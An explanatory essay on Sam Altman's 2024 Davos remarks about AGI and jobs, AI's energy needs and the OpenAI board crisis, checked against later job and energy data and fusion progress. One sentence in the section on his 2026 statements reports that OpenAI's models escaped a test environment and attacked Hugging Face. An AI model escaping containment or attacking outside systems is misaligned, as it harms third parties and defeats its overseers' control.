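# Sam Altman at Davos in January 2024: AGI, energy and the OpenAI board crisis

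## Where Altman spoke and what record survives

Sam Altman is the co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In January 2024 he gave three interviews and sat on one panel over three days in Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting. He said that artificial general intelligence would change the world less than people expected, that future AI would need a breakthrough in energy, and that OpenAI's recent boardroom crisis held a lesson about preparation.

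Altman, then 38, had run the start-up accelerator Y Combinator until 2019. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and The Economist's *A conversation with OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Microsoft’s Satya Nadella* still described it as governed by the nonprofit and its original charter. By 2024 OpenAI had added a business arm with a cap on investors' profits, and Microsoft had reportedly invested more than $13 billion, according to Pringle (2024) in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*. The Economist (2024) gave Microsoft's reported stake as 49%. But the nonprofit's directors controlled OpenAI. They could dismiss the chief executive and, as Fortune (2023) explained, answered to no shareholders. Under the charter, their primary duty is "to humanity". The directors fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Five days later he was reinstated, and most of them were leaving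 the board.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Economist's *The Sam and Satya show* (2024) used a looser test, most intellectual tasks, which a system might pass while still being unable to do most paid jobs. The definition mattered financially because, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to the resulting system. When The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, raised this clause in Davos, Altman played it down as a chance for the board to "sit down" and reconsider. In the same conversation he said, "I don't think anybody agrees anymore what AGI means." His forecasts about AGI are harder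 to test because he did not settle on a definition.

The Davos meeting is partly a conference and partly a week of corporate appointments. Quartz described the participants as mainly billionaires, business leaders and lobbyists. News organisations run their own stages alongside the official sessions, and Altman did much of his speaking on those stages.

### The week in order

On Tuesday 16 January, Altman and Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, spoke with Brad Stone of Bloomberg at Bloomberg House. The best-known versions of Altman's AGI and energy claims come from this conversation. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) reported the energy remarks that evening. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024) also says he made them on Tuesday, at a Bloomberg event on the sidelines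 of the Forum.

Altman gave two more interviews on Wednesday 17 January. He spoke to the journalist Ina Fried at Axios House. Minton Beddoes also interviewed him with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in what VentureBeat called the two men's first joint public appearance since the firing. SCMP's *Davos 2024* (2024) reported that Nadella, speaking on his own in Davos the day before, had said he had no issue with OpenAI's governance structure.

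The panel followed on the morning of Thursday 18 January, in an official Forum session called "Technology in a Turbulent World". The CNN host Fareed Zakaria moderated. The other panelists were Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, Julie Sweet of the consultancy Accenture, Albert Bourla of the drug maker Pfizer, and Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's finance minister. The panel was friendly to Altman. Benioff told the audience that Salesforce was a partner of OpenAI's, and Hunt called the world "incredibly lucky" to have people like Altman. Zakaria asked Altman about the fears of Elon Musk and others, but left the board crisis for his closing question. Sweet joked that Altman had only 42 seconds left to answer. He took longer, but there was no time for a follow-up.

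The three claims are only part of what Altman discussed that week. He also took questions on the year's elections, military use of OpenAI's models, the New York Times's copyright suit against the company, and whether ChatGPT should answer differently for users with different values. He told Fried that this last possibility would make "a lot of people uncomfortable".

Ten days later, on 28 January, Zakaria's own programme aired Altman's part of the panel, billed in the episode's title as an interview with him. In the transcript of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2024), Zakaria introduces the item by saying that he had moderated a panel in Davos with Altman on it. The questions and answers that follow are from the Forum's stage, with the other four speakers edited out, so the broadcast is not a fifth appearance.

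### How far each record can be trusted

The panel is by far the best documented. The World Economic Forum published a full transcript, with a warning that speech-recognition software had produced it and that it might contain errors. One of its errors makes Zakaria appear to accuse OpenAI of using New York Times articles "excessively and properly", when he almost certainly said "improperly".

CNN's version, itself marked as a rush transcript, can be used to check the passages that survived the edit. The two agree closely. Altman's observation that each step towards very powerful AI gives everyone "plus 10 crazy points" reads the same in both. The differences are small, and neither version is always the better one. The Forum's text has Altman saying that releasing models early gives time to society "or institutions", where CNN's "our institutions" makes better sense. CNN's has him admitting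 to "our owner nervousness", which the Forum correctly gives as "our own". The wording of Altman's longer answers is therefore about as reliable as an unofficial transcript can make it.

The broadcast is a poor substitute for the full session, however, because CNN's cuts changed the balance of what Altman said. On the panel, he praised the progress in alignment (getting an AI system to act on the values and intentions its makers have for it) between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models. He added that he did not think current techniques would "scale all the way to much more powerful systems". CNN aired the praise but cut that qualification. It also cut his admission that OpenAI's board "had gotten too small", which was half of what he said about the crisis.

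The record of the Bloomberg interview is worse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anna Makanju Talk AI Expansion, US Politics* preserves the audio, but Bloomberg posted it without a transcript, so the printed quotations depend on what individual reporters heard. Pringle, who quoted the interview at greatest length, has Altman asking Stone whether he wanted to spend "their time" on the "soap opera" of the firing. Business Insider's *Sam Altman wants people to move on from the 'soap opera'* (2024) has "our time". That difference is unimportant, but another line in Pringle's article matters more. In it, Altman says it is important to have "an entity that confides" but that this entity must have some accountability too, which makes little sense as printed. He may have said something like "can fire", which would fit both the sound and his subject, the board's power over him, but that is a guess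 and only the audio could settle it.

Paraphrase also distorts the record. *Key statements from OpenAI at WEF Davos*, published in the newsletter Ben's Bites, lists "slightly paraphrased" statements from the Bloomberg conversation. Most are Altman's and a few are Makanju's, but the list doesn't mark which are whose. One item has AGI arriving "soon", while VentureBeat more tentatively reported that it could come in the "reasonably close-ish future". VentureBeat's wording is the safer source for the timing. The two accounts match word for word on the central point, that AGI will change the world "much less than we all think", so that sentence is safe to quote.

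Axios published selected quotations from its Wednesday interview in a summary, *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways*. The Economist, which also interviewed Altman that day, limited its full video to subscribers and printed short extracts in the magazine. *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella on their vision*, a 45-minute Economist podcast episode, drew on the same conversation, and the magazine offered podcast transcripts on request.

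Of Altman's claims, his lesson about the board has the least doubtful wording, because he gave it twice. On Wednesday he told Fried the lesson was not to let "important but not urgent problems fester", and on Thursday he used nearly the same phrase to Zakaria.

### How the reports drifted

Inexact quotation began during the panel itself, with a sign that Altman keeps above his desk. *Davos 2024* (Whiting, 2024), the Forum's own article about the panel, opens with the sign. Benioff told the audience that it read, roughly, "I don't know what's going to happen next". Altman corrected him, saying that the sign reads that *no one* knows what happens next, which he called "an important difference". A few minutes later Hunt cited it as saying that no one knows the future. Since the wording changed within a single session, some loose quotation in the next day's journalism is to be expected.

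Reporters made more mistakes with dates than with anything else, misdating three of Altman's four appearances. Business Insider put the Bloomberg interview on Monday, but it must have taken place later. OODAloop's summary of a CNBC report notes that Altman took a question during the interview prompted by Donald Trump's victory in the Iowa caucus, and it was already Tuesday in Switzerland when Iowa's Republicans voted on Monday evening. Davies (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls firing saga 'ridiculous' and has a softer tone*, put the conversation with Nadella on Tuesday, perhaps confusing it with Nadella's separate remarks that day. Businessworld put the panel on Friday, although NDTV and others correctly put it on Thursday.

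Press coverage also blurred the settings in which Altman spoke. In April 2024 Fortune (2024) quoted his line that there is "no way to get there without a breakthrough" in energy and attributed it to "a Davos panel". It cannot have been the panel with Zakaria. In the Forum's transcript of that session, Altman never brings up electricity, and only Hunt mentions energy, when worrying about how much of it countries might put into weapons. GZERO Media's *Different views* also called the Bloomberg and Economist interviews "panels", and ran quotations from the two together in one short article.

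This matters more when a quotation loses its subject as well as its setting. TechRadar reused the energy line as a quote of the day, under a headline presenting it as a reality check on the path to superintelligent AI. The article opened with doubts about whether language models can ever rival human intelligence. It later explained that Altman was talking about energy production, but a reader who saw only the headline would think he meant that AI research itself had stalled.

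The most confusing case is the "two-week freakout", a phrase from the Economist interview. VentureBeat reported Altman as predicting that once OpenAI reaches AGI, the world will "freak out for two weeks" and people will go back to "human things". GZERO Media reported him as recalling the reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the previous March: "There was a two-week freak-out with GPT-4". It looks as if somebody misheard him.

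Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says there's no 'big red button'* draws on The Economist's video and reports the idea in two separate answers. Asked about ChatGPT's future, Altman recalled how quickly alarm over GPT-4 had turned into complaints that it was slow. He later predicted the same pattern for more advanced AI, which Windows Central called "superintelligence", a term usually kept for AI well beyond AGI. The Economist's own article agrees with VentureBeat that the prediction concerned AGI, but words the line differently, as "a two-week freakout and then people will go on with their lives". Both publications put their versions in quotation marks. Either Altman said it more than once or at least one writer changed his wording, so the idea can be attributed to him with more confidence than the exact sentence.

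Businessworld's misdated article also contains a more serious error. It reported that Altman had suggested the board's small size and conversations about AGI "played a pivotal role" in his firing. In the transcript, Zakaria asks what lesson Altman learned, not why he was fired. Altman replies that OpenAI had known its board was too small and had neglected the problem, and that he expects tension to rise as the world gets closer to AGI. He does not explain the directors' reasons.

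## AGI would change the world less than feared: his statements and the job figures

According to VentureBeat, Altman said in the Bloomberg interview that AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future" and would change both the world and jobs "much less than we all think". The forecast is surprising from the head of OpenAI, because the company's charter defines AGI as machines that do most paid work better than people, which would presumably change jobs a great deal. Altman gave his reasons in pieces, mostly at his other appearances that week.

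### Why he expected less change

Altman's simplest reason was the experience with AI so far. GZERO Media reported that in the Economist interview he called AI "much more of a tool than I expected" and said it was "not yet replacing jobs". That was a fair description of early 2024. On the panel he described a system that was "often totally wrong", which people used for brainstorming or for code they could check. But he also called its capability extremely limited and expected much better models within the year, so the mild effects of a tool that needs constant checking are weak evidence about AGI.

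He also expected AGI to arrive gradually. He called it a "surprisingly continuous thing", with each year's model a lot better than the last, and compared ChatGPT's progress to the iPhone's, from the rudimentary phone of 2007 to the iPhone 15. But phones changed daily life enormously over those years even though no single iPhone changed everything, so gradual arrival softens the shock in any one year without reducing the total change.

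Altman gave his best-known example, chess, when Zakaria asked what would be left for people to do if AI could out-analyse and perhaps out-empathise them. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, commentators announced the end of the game. Altman said that chess has never been more popular, and that almost no one watches two AIs play each other. He added that when he finishes a book he loves, he wants to know all about its author. This is a good argument about work in which the customer is partly paying for the person, such as sport, performance and perhaps teaching. It is much weaker for payroll or insurance claims, where the customer never meets the worker. Altman partly conceded this, admitting that this time "does feel different" because general-purpose cognition is so close to what people treasure about humanity.

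Finally, he thought people would move up to deciding and coordinating. He used his own job as an example. He is "certainly not a great AI researcher", but he works out what OpenAI should do and gets others to do it. Everyone's job, he said, would come to look a little more like that. But deciding and coordinating are also economically valuable work. AGI in the charter's sense might do them better than people too, and Altman didn't explain why it wouldn't.

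### Slow, small or safe

Altman's sentence could mean that AGI will disrupt society slowly, have little effect even in the long run, or not be very dangerous. Taken alone, it best fits the second reading, because it is about how much the world will change and sets no time limit. But that reading is hard to reconcile with his other statements that week.

Later in the same Bloomberg interview, according to the technology critic Paris Marx in Disconnect (2024), Altman imagined "the cost of cognition" falling by a factor of a thousand or a million. Anyone could then build a company of "10,000 great virtual employees" who never sleep. "This is going to happen," he said. He had used the millionfold figure before. In a November 2023 interview reported by Mi3, he complained that intelligence was too expensive to give every customer "because it's actually human", which makes it fairly clear that he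 expected human work to get cheaper. On the Wednesday he also told Axios that AI would "vastly accelerate" scientific discovery, though not in 2024, and that this would be "a big, big deal". These statements are very hard to reconcile with a small long-run effect, and most of what he said fits a prediction of slow disruption better.

The reading that Altman saw little danger in AGI has the least support, although news reports encouraged it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says human-level AI is coming* opened by attributing to him the view that concerns about AI dramatically disrupting the world were "overblown". On the panel, Zakaria invited him to explain why Elon Musk and other worried people were wrong. Altman declined, saying he didn't think they were "guaranteed to be wrong". He could easily imagine AI having massive effects and said that "it could go very wrong". He expected OpenAI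 to need new alignment methods for much more powerful systems and thought it was good that people were afraid.

Altman's answer to the danger was iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models to the public so that society and the technology can adjust to each other. While the models are still weak, users learn what the models get wrong and institutions have time to work out rules. OpenAI then corrects course before releasing something stronger. The policy therefore depends on disruption being slow. If capabilities jumped, or if a mistake did irreversible harm, the correction would come too late. Altman himself named another weakness when he said the hardest part is when a system is right 99.99% of the time "and you let your guard down". People may have stopped checking for errors by the time such a rare one appears.

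Zakaria also asked whether people would have to trust a black box. Altman replied that he can't inspect the 100 trillion synapses in another person's brain either, but he can ask for their reasoning and judge whether it makes sense. He expected AI systems to explain their steps in the same way, and researchers to "X-ray" them more thoroughly than any human brain. Asking for reasons helps only if the stated steps are the ones that produced the answer. Altman thought the question of who decides an AI's values was even harder, and said that companies like his had to find a way to get society's input.

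### The critics

VentureBeat compared the Davos remarks with "Planning for AGI and Beyond", an essay Altman had published in February 2023. In it, he warned that a misaligned superintelligent AI "could cause grievous harm to the world" and said that a successful one could turbocharge the global economy. VentureBeat found the new tone "far less prophetic" and noted that it followed the departure of most of a board preoccupied with AGI's dangers. Altman's tone did change, and the contrast is greater with a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. It is harder to show that his beliefs changed. He had already argued in the 2023 essay for adjusting to powerful AI incrementally, and the day after VentureBeat published its article, he told the panel that things could go very wrong.

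Marx thought the change was self-interested. He argued that Altman talked up existential danger in 2023 to distract people from present harms and to steer regulation. By January 2024 regulation was less of a threat and Altman had cemented his hold on OpenAI, so "the scaremongering is not as necessary". The AGI clause alone gave Altman a commercial reason to make AGI's arrival sound unremarkable, but that doesn't make what he said false. Marx's theory also doesn't easily explain why Altman volunteered on the panel that alignment methods were inadequate. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says Human-Tier AI Is Coming Soon*, complained that the forecast is easy for a man whose wealth would insulate him from human obsolescence. That is a good reason to ask other people about the harms, but it isn't evidence about how many jobs will be lost.

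Hetzner (2024), writing for Fortune in *ChatGPT’s creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better*, found Altman's answer about human competence unconvincing. Hetzner took Altman to mean that people will keep making the decisions because they forgive human errors more readily than a machine's. This would be a poor reason to leave humans in charge. But in the World Economic Forum transcript, Altman makes the remark about forgiveness in an earlier answer, about how safe self-driving cars must be before people accept them. Hetzner joined the two answers and left out Altman's main argument, which was about chess. The verdict still seems right to me, because the chess argument covers only part of the economy.

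GZERO Media contrasted Altman's optimism with a warning from the International Monetary Fund that AI could adversely affect 40% of jobs worldwide and worsen inequality. The Fund's own term was "exposed", which includes jobs that AI may make more productive, so its estimate is compatible with Altman's forecast. Altman responded to such warnings by saying that "contemporaneous accounts of tech revolutions are always wrong", a claim that would also apply to his own forecast.

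### What he said afterwards

Altman repeated the claim in December 2024 at the New York Times's DealBook Summit. In *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Heath reported for The Verge that Altman guessed AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". Altman added that many of the safety concerns "don't come at the AGI moment". This claim is narrower than the one he made in Davos because it leaves room for the dangers to come later.

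During 2025 he talked more about disruption. *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quoted him in August as saying that "some classes of jobs will totally go away". In September, according to Fortune (2025), he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's present tasks in the "not very distant future". That figure refers to tasks rather than jobs, but it is large for someone who expects jobs to change little.

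In May 2026, he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He did not rule out the risk, saying "it still may" materialise.

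Two months later he made a bold claim about AI's importance. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the Relentless podcast, using a term for the point at which AI surpasses humans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, noted that Altman's singularity is gradual and begins while daily life still seems normal. The remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and that OpenAI could shut them down. Even if Jackson is right, the episode is evidence against the idea that powerful AI poses little danger.

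In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that after GPT-4 he had expected much more disruption very quickly, with the software business "up for grabs right away". Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him as explaining that "the economy just has so much inertia". He said people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way, and he thought this inertia was probably a good feature of society.

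Altman's admissions in 2026 that he had expected too many job losses are puzzling, because he had publicly predicted the opposite at Davos in January 2024. Ten months after GPT-4's release, he said there that even AGI would change jobs less than people thought.

In 2023 he may have expected heavy job losses, then dropped the idea by January 2024. His remark that AI was more of a tool than he had expected supports this. But by August 2025 he was again predicting the end of whole classes of jobs, and in Sydney he presented his optimism as something he had since learned. He described letting an AI answer his messages and discovering how much people care about dealing with a person. He had made the same argument about chess in Davos more than two years earlier.

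The less charitable explanation is that Altman adjusts his public forecasts to suit his audience. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, linked the 2026 optimism to Americans' dislike of AI and said it was hard to tell whether the industry had changed its forecasts or only its narrative. Reuters also reported that OpenAI was about to file for a stock-market listing. Altman's public statements don't show whether this explanation is right, but even if his Davos forecast proves accurate, it will be hard to attribute it to a settled view.

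### The job figures

By 2026, economists could compare Altman's claim about jobs with payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by the extent to which language models could do their tasks, splits them into five groups, and compares employment by age.

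They found no widespread job displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They cite an earlier study by Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab that also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

Young workers are the exception. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in jobs where workers use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

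Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists attributed the gap to interest rates rather than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it persists when they leave out technology firms, but they don't claim to have proved that AI caused it. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they control for education. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which leans towards big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. I think the 19% is good evidence that something has gone wrong for young people in these occupations, but weaker evidence of how much of it AI caused.

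A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US is less favourable to Altman. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) says the report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The fall of 700,000 doesn't, but AI is only one possible cause of it. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) had also pointed to companies correcting their pandemic overhiring.

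Surveys that ask workers about lost jobs can easily miss a hiring slowdown, because a graduate who was never hired has no lost job to report. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, and about 9% reported a promotion or advancement related to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and they may not know why their employer let them go.

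Some figures suggest the opposite. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* noted that openings for software engineers on Indeed had risen by over 18% in a year, while all openings had fallen by 4.3%. Software is among the occupations where one would expect AI to displace workers first. Overall, jobs had changed less by late 2026 than the gloomier forecasts implied, though this was less clearly true for people trying to start a white-collar career.

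### Why the forecast is hard to score

Altman's forecast was about what would happen once AGI existed, so the figures for 2026 test it only if AGI had arrived by then. He has made that almost impossible to establish. In a 2026 talk summarised in TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, he said that the word AGI "has ceased to have much meaning". If OpenAI called a fairly modest system AGI, the prediction that AGI will matter little would come true almost by definition.

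The phrase "than we all think" also makes Altman's prediction hard to test, because there is no record of what everyone expected. The payroll data support him if people expected mass unemployment within three years, but not if they expected AI to barely affect hiring.

He also gave no date by which to judge the effect. In the same 2026 talk, he said the cost of answering a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-5.4. By that measure, the cost of cognition had already fallen by the lower end of his Davos prediction, without broad job losses. This could mean that the effect on jobs will stay small, or that employers have barely begun to use what they can now buy. Altman favours the second explanation. He called economic adoption "still very early" in Sydney, according to Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026).

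Altman has since proposed two thresholds to replace AGI. The first is the point at which data centres contain more cognitive capacity than exists outside them, which he put at "maybe late 2028". Employment could be rising or falling when that happens. The second is the point at which chief executives, presidents and Nobel laureates can't do their jobs without heavy use of AI, so it can be reached only if they still have those jobs.

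## AI needs an energy breakthrough: the claim and the power built since

In the Bloomberg interview, Altman predicted that cognition would become a thousand or a million times cheaper. He also said that supplying the electricity for this would take a breakthrough.

### The argument

Altman thought the two important "currencies" of the future would be computing and energy. Marx quoted him in Disconnect as saying that "we still don't appreciate the energy needs of this technology".

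Altman then turned to energy supply. "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough," he said, according to Reuters. His candidates were nuclear fusion, much cheaper solar power combined with storage, or something else at massive scale. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, and no company yet sells power from it. Solar panels and batteries already work, so the breakthrough there would be a lower cost. He also wished the world would embrace fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that powers today's nuclear plants. Marx reported that Altman expected the breakthrough to come in fission, but Reuters and Bloomberg both reported that he named fusion. The difference matters because countries can already build fission reactors.

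Altman also thought AI's demand for power would be good for clean energy. According to Bloomberg Law, he said it would force investment in the technologies that could meet this demand, "none of which are the ones that are burning carbon". In the meantime, he said, people would have to "do something dramatic" about rising temperatures. He suggested "geoengineering as a stopgap", meaning deliberate intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight back into space.

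That makes three predictions: demand would exceed expectations, existing sources could not meet it, and the new money would go to clean power.

### The first reactions

Reuters led its short report with the claim that future AI would use vastly more power than people expected. It also noted that Altman had personally put $375 million into Helion Energy, a fusion company.

DeGeurin, writing for Popular Science, thought it unlikely that fusion reactors would power AI "anytime soon". His article gives 2024 as the expected date for a prototype reactor, which is almost certainly a misprint. He added that OpenAI kept its training methods closed, so outsiders could only guess how much computing it would need. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman at Davos* questioned whether "faster chatbots and content generators" were the best use of nuclear power. It also wrongly described Microsoft as Helion's owner, when Microsoft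 had only agreed to buy its electricity.

Marx made the most substantial objection, which was that Altman never considered using less AI when Stone raised its effect on the climate. Altman asked the public to trust in a breakthrough that "may never materialize", while his company kept building AI into more of daily life. If the breakthrough doesn't come, the data centres will still need power.

One reply is that growing demand pays for new supply. When a technology company commits to buying electricity for many years, a developer can borrow against that income to build plants that nobody would otherwise finance. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, gives this some support. It says the AI boom could speed up innovation in the electricity sector if the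 spending continues and governments help. One data-centre operator had recently signed up for the largest battery project by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous record-holder. Investors had also begun to tie the value of some nuclear companies and energy start-ups more closely to AI, but they did the same with gas turbine manufacturers. The reply is a good argument that new supply will be built, but it doesn't show that the supply will be clean.

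### How much electricity AI uses

A gigawatt of power is roughly the output of one large reactor. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy. Helion's plant for Microsoft is supposed to produce at least 50 megawatts, so the data centre would need 20 such plants, plus a few more to cover maintenance shutdowns.

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA, the amount 55 of those one-gigawatt centres would use. The agency expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of global electricity demand. Consumption by centres built for AI rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

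This growth is very fast, but it has not surprised the IEA. A year earlier, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* had projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, and the estimate has since changed by only about half a percent. Altman may still have been right about what most people expected in January 2024, since the IEA made its first estimate more than a year after he spoke, when it had already studied AI closely. It is harder to argue that specialists still underestimate the demand, although the IEA thinks demand could exceed its forecast after 2030, once manufacturers catch up with orders for chips and electrical equipment.

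The IEA found that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under half of what the one-gigawatt centre would use. But generating video, or running an AI agent through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple query, and these uses are spreading. Marx's call for moderation therefore applies much more strongly to them than to ordinary chat.

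Data centres also account for a fairly small part of the rise in electricity use. *World Energy Outlook 2025*, the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of the IEA's annual forecast, attributes less than 10% of global demand growth to them. In the main scenario, global use rises by almost 1,000 terawatt-hours each year until 2035, with much of the increase coming from industry, appliances and cooling. The IEA's figures for data centres imply an extra 93 terawatt-hours a year to 2030. That extra load falls mostly on the United States, China and the European Union, though, so it can badly strain a local grid even though it adds little to the world total.

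### What has supplied the growth

AI has expanded since 2024 without an energy breakthrough. Satellite tracking by the IEA shows that the capacity of the largest AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, and none of their power came from fusion. In 2025, solar contributed the most to growth in the world's energy supply for the first time, followed by gas, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. That ranking covers all energy use, and data centres are only a small part of it, but it shows which sources the world can expand quickly.

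Altman's list included cheap solar with storage, so he could claim some credit for solar, although solar power had been getting cheaper for decades before he spoke. If a few more years of the same trend count as a breakthrough, his claim becomes very hard to refute.

Developers are short of time and equipment. They can open a data centre in two or three years, while power plants and grid connections usually take longer. Many American developers have responded by planning their own gas plants next to the data centre. About a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building by the time of the IEA's April report. In that report, the agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

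Powering an AI data centre with on-site gas is difficult. The centre's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and there is no grid to fall back on when a turbine fails. The IEA calculates that developers need to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the centre demands. They also have to wait for turbines, because orders rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers can't keep up. A new kind of reactor would not relieve these pressures soon, because it would still need a licence, large-scale manufacturing and, in most cases, a connection to the same congested grid.

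Altman's second prediction therefore looks wrong for the AI of 2026 and, if the IEA's forecast holds, for that of 2030. He never specified where "there" was, so he may have had something much larger in mind. If data centres' consumption kept growing after 2030 at 15% a year, the rate the IEA expected for 2024 to 2030, it would reach about 3,800 terawatt-hours by 2040. The increase over that decade, some 2,900 terawatt-hours, is about as much as the IEA already expects worldwide electricity demand to grow in three years. Meeting it would be expensive and probably dirty, but it wouldn't obviously require new physics. Demand would have to grow much faster than that for Altman to be right.

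The gas plants also contradict his third prediction as he stated it. Companies are burning carbon to run AI and ordering equipment to burn more. The IEA expects data centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. Clean power has gained as well. Operators could install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries in data centres by 2030, partly to smooth out those sudden swings in load. These figures cover the whole industry, and OpenAI's own energy mix could be cleaner or dirtier. A weaker version of the prediction, that AI would draw some investment into clean technology, has held up well.

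### Helion's slipping date

Helion is the best test of Altman's hopes for fusion because it promised power years before its competitors, nearly all of which aim for the 2030s at the earliest. Every fusion developer is trying to reach net electricity, the point at which a reactor generates more electricity than it consumes. Helion originally expected its prototype, Polaris, to demonstrate this as soon as 2024.

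*Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* (Blum, 2026) reported in February 2026 that Polaris had heated its plasma, the electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place, to 150 million degrees. But heat is only one of the requirements, and Helion has since lowered its goal. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company now speaks of "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more electricity than it made. Helion explained that the industry had never defined net electricity well and that the term caused confusion.

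Helion's first commercial plant, Orion, is under construction in Malaga, Washington. In June the state's health department granted it licences for radioactive materials and radioactive air emissions (Łysoń, 2026, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*). In October, *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* (Stiffler, 2026) described a possible federal grant to develop chips that can handle the huge electrical pulses Helion's machines need.

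The schedule has become vaguer. In the summer of 2025 Helion still said it would supply Microsoft with electricity in 2028. During 2026 it removed that prediction from its website, where it now promises "initial operations" in 2028 without defining the term. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that Orion would "in no universe" reach 50 megawatts that year, and full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. Siebens said the Microsoft contract requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. Whether it must also deliver power by then is unclear, so Helion might meet the deadline without supplying any electricity.

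Some physicists doubt that the design can work. Timothée Nicolas argued in a 2026 paper that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude". Karl Lackner questioned the assumption that the fuel's ions can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, which matters because hot electrons radiate energy away. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can finish each pulse before the ions cool. Nicolas admits to being on the pessimistic side about fusion companies in general. Helion publishes less about its research than its rivals do, so outsiders have difficulty checking its reply. Even if Orion reaches full power in 2029, it will supply a twentieth of the power a one-gigawatt data centre needs.

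### Altman's stake

Altman had chaired the fusion company Helion since 2015 when he told the Bloomberg audience that AI's needs were a reason to invest more in fusion. He had contributed $375 million of Helion's $500 million funding round in 2021, and he also chaired Oklo, which was developing small fission reactors. In 2023, Helion had agreed to sell power to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* points out that this agreement put Altman on both sides of a relationship that could benefit him personally.

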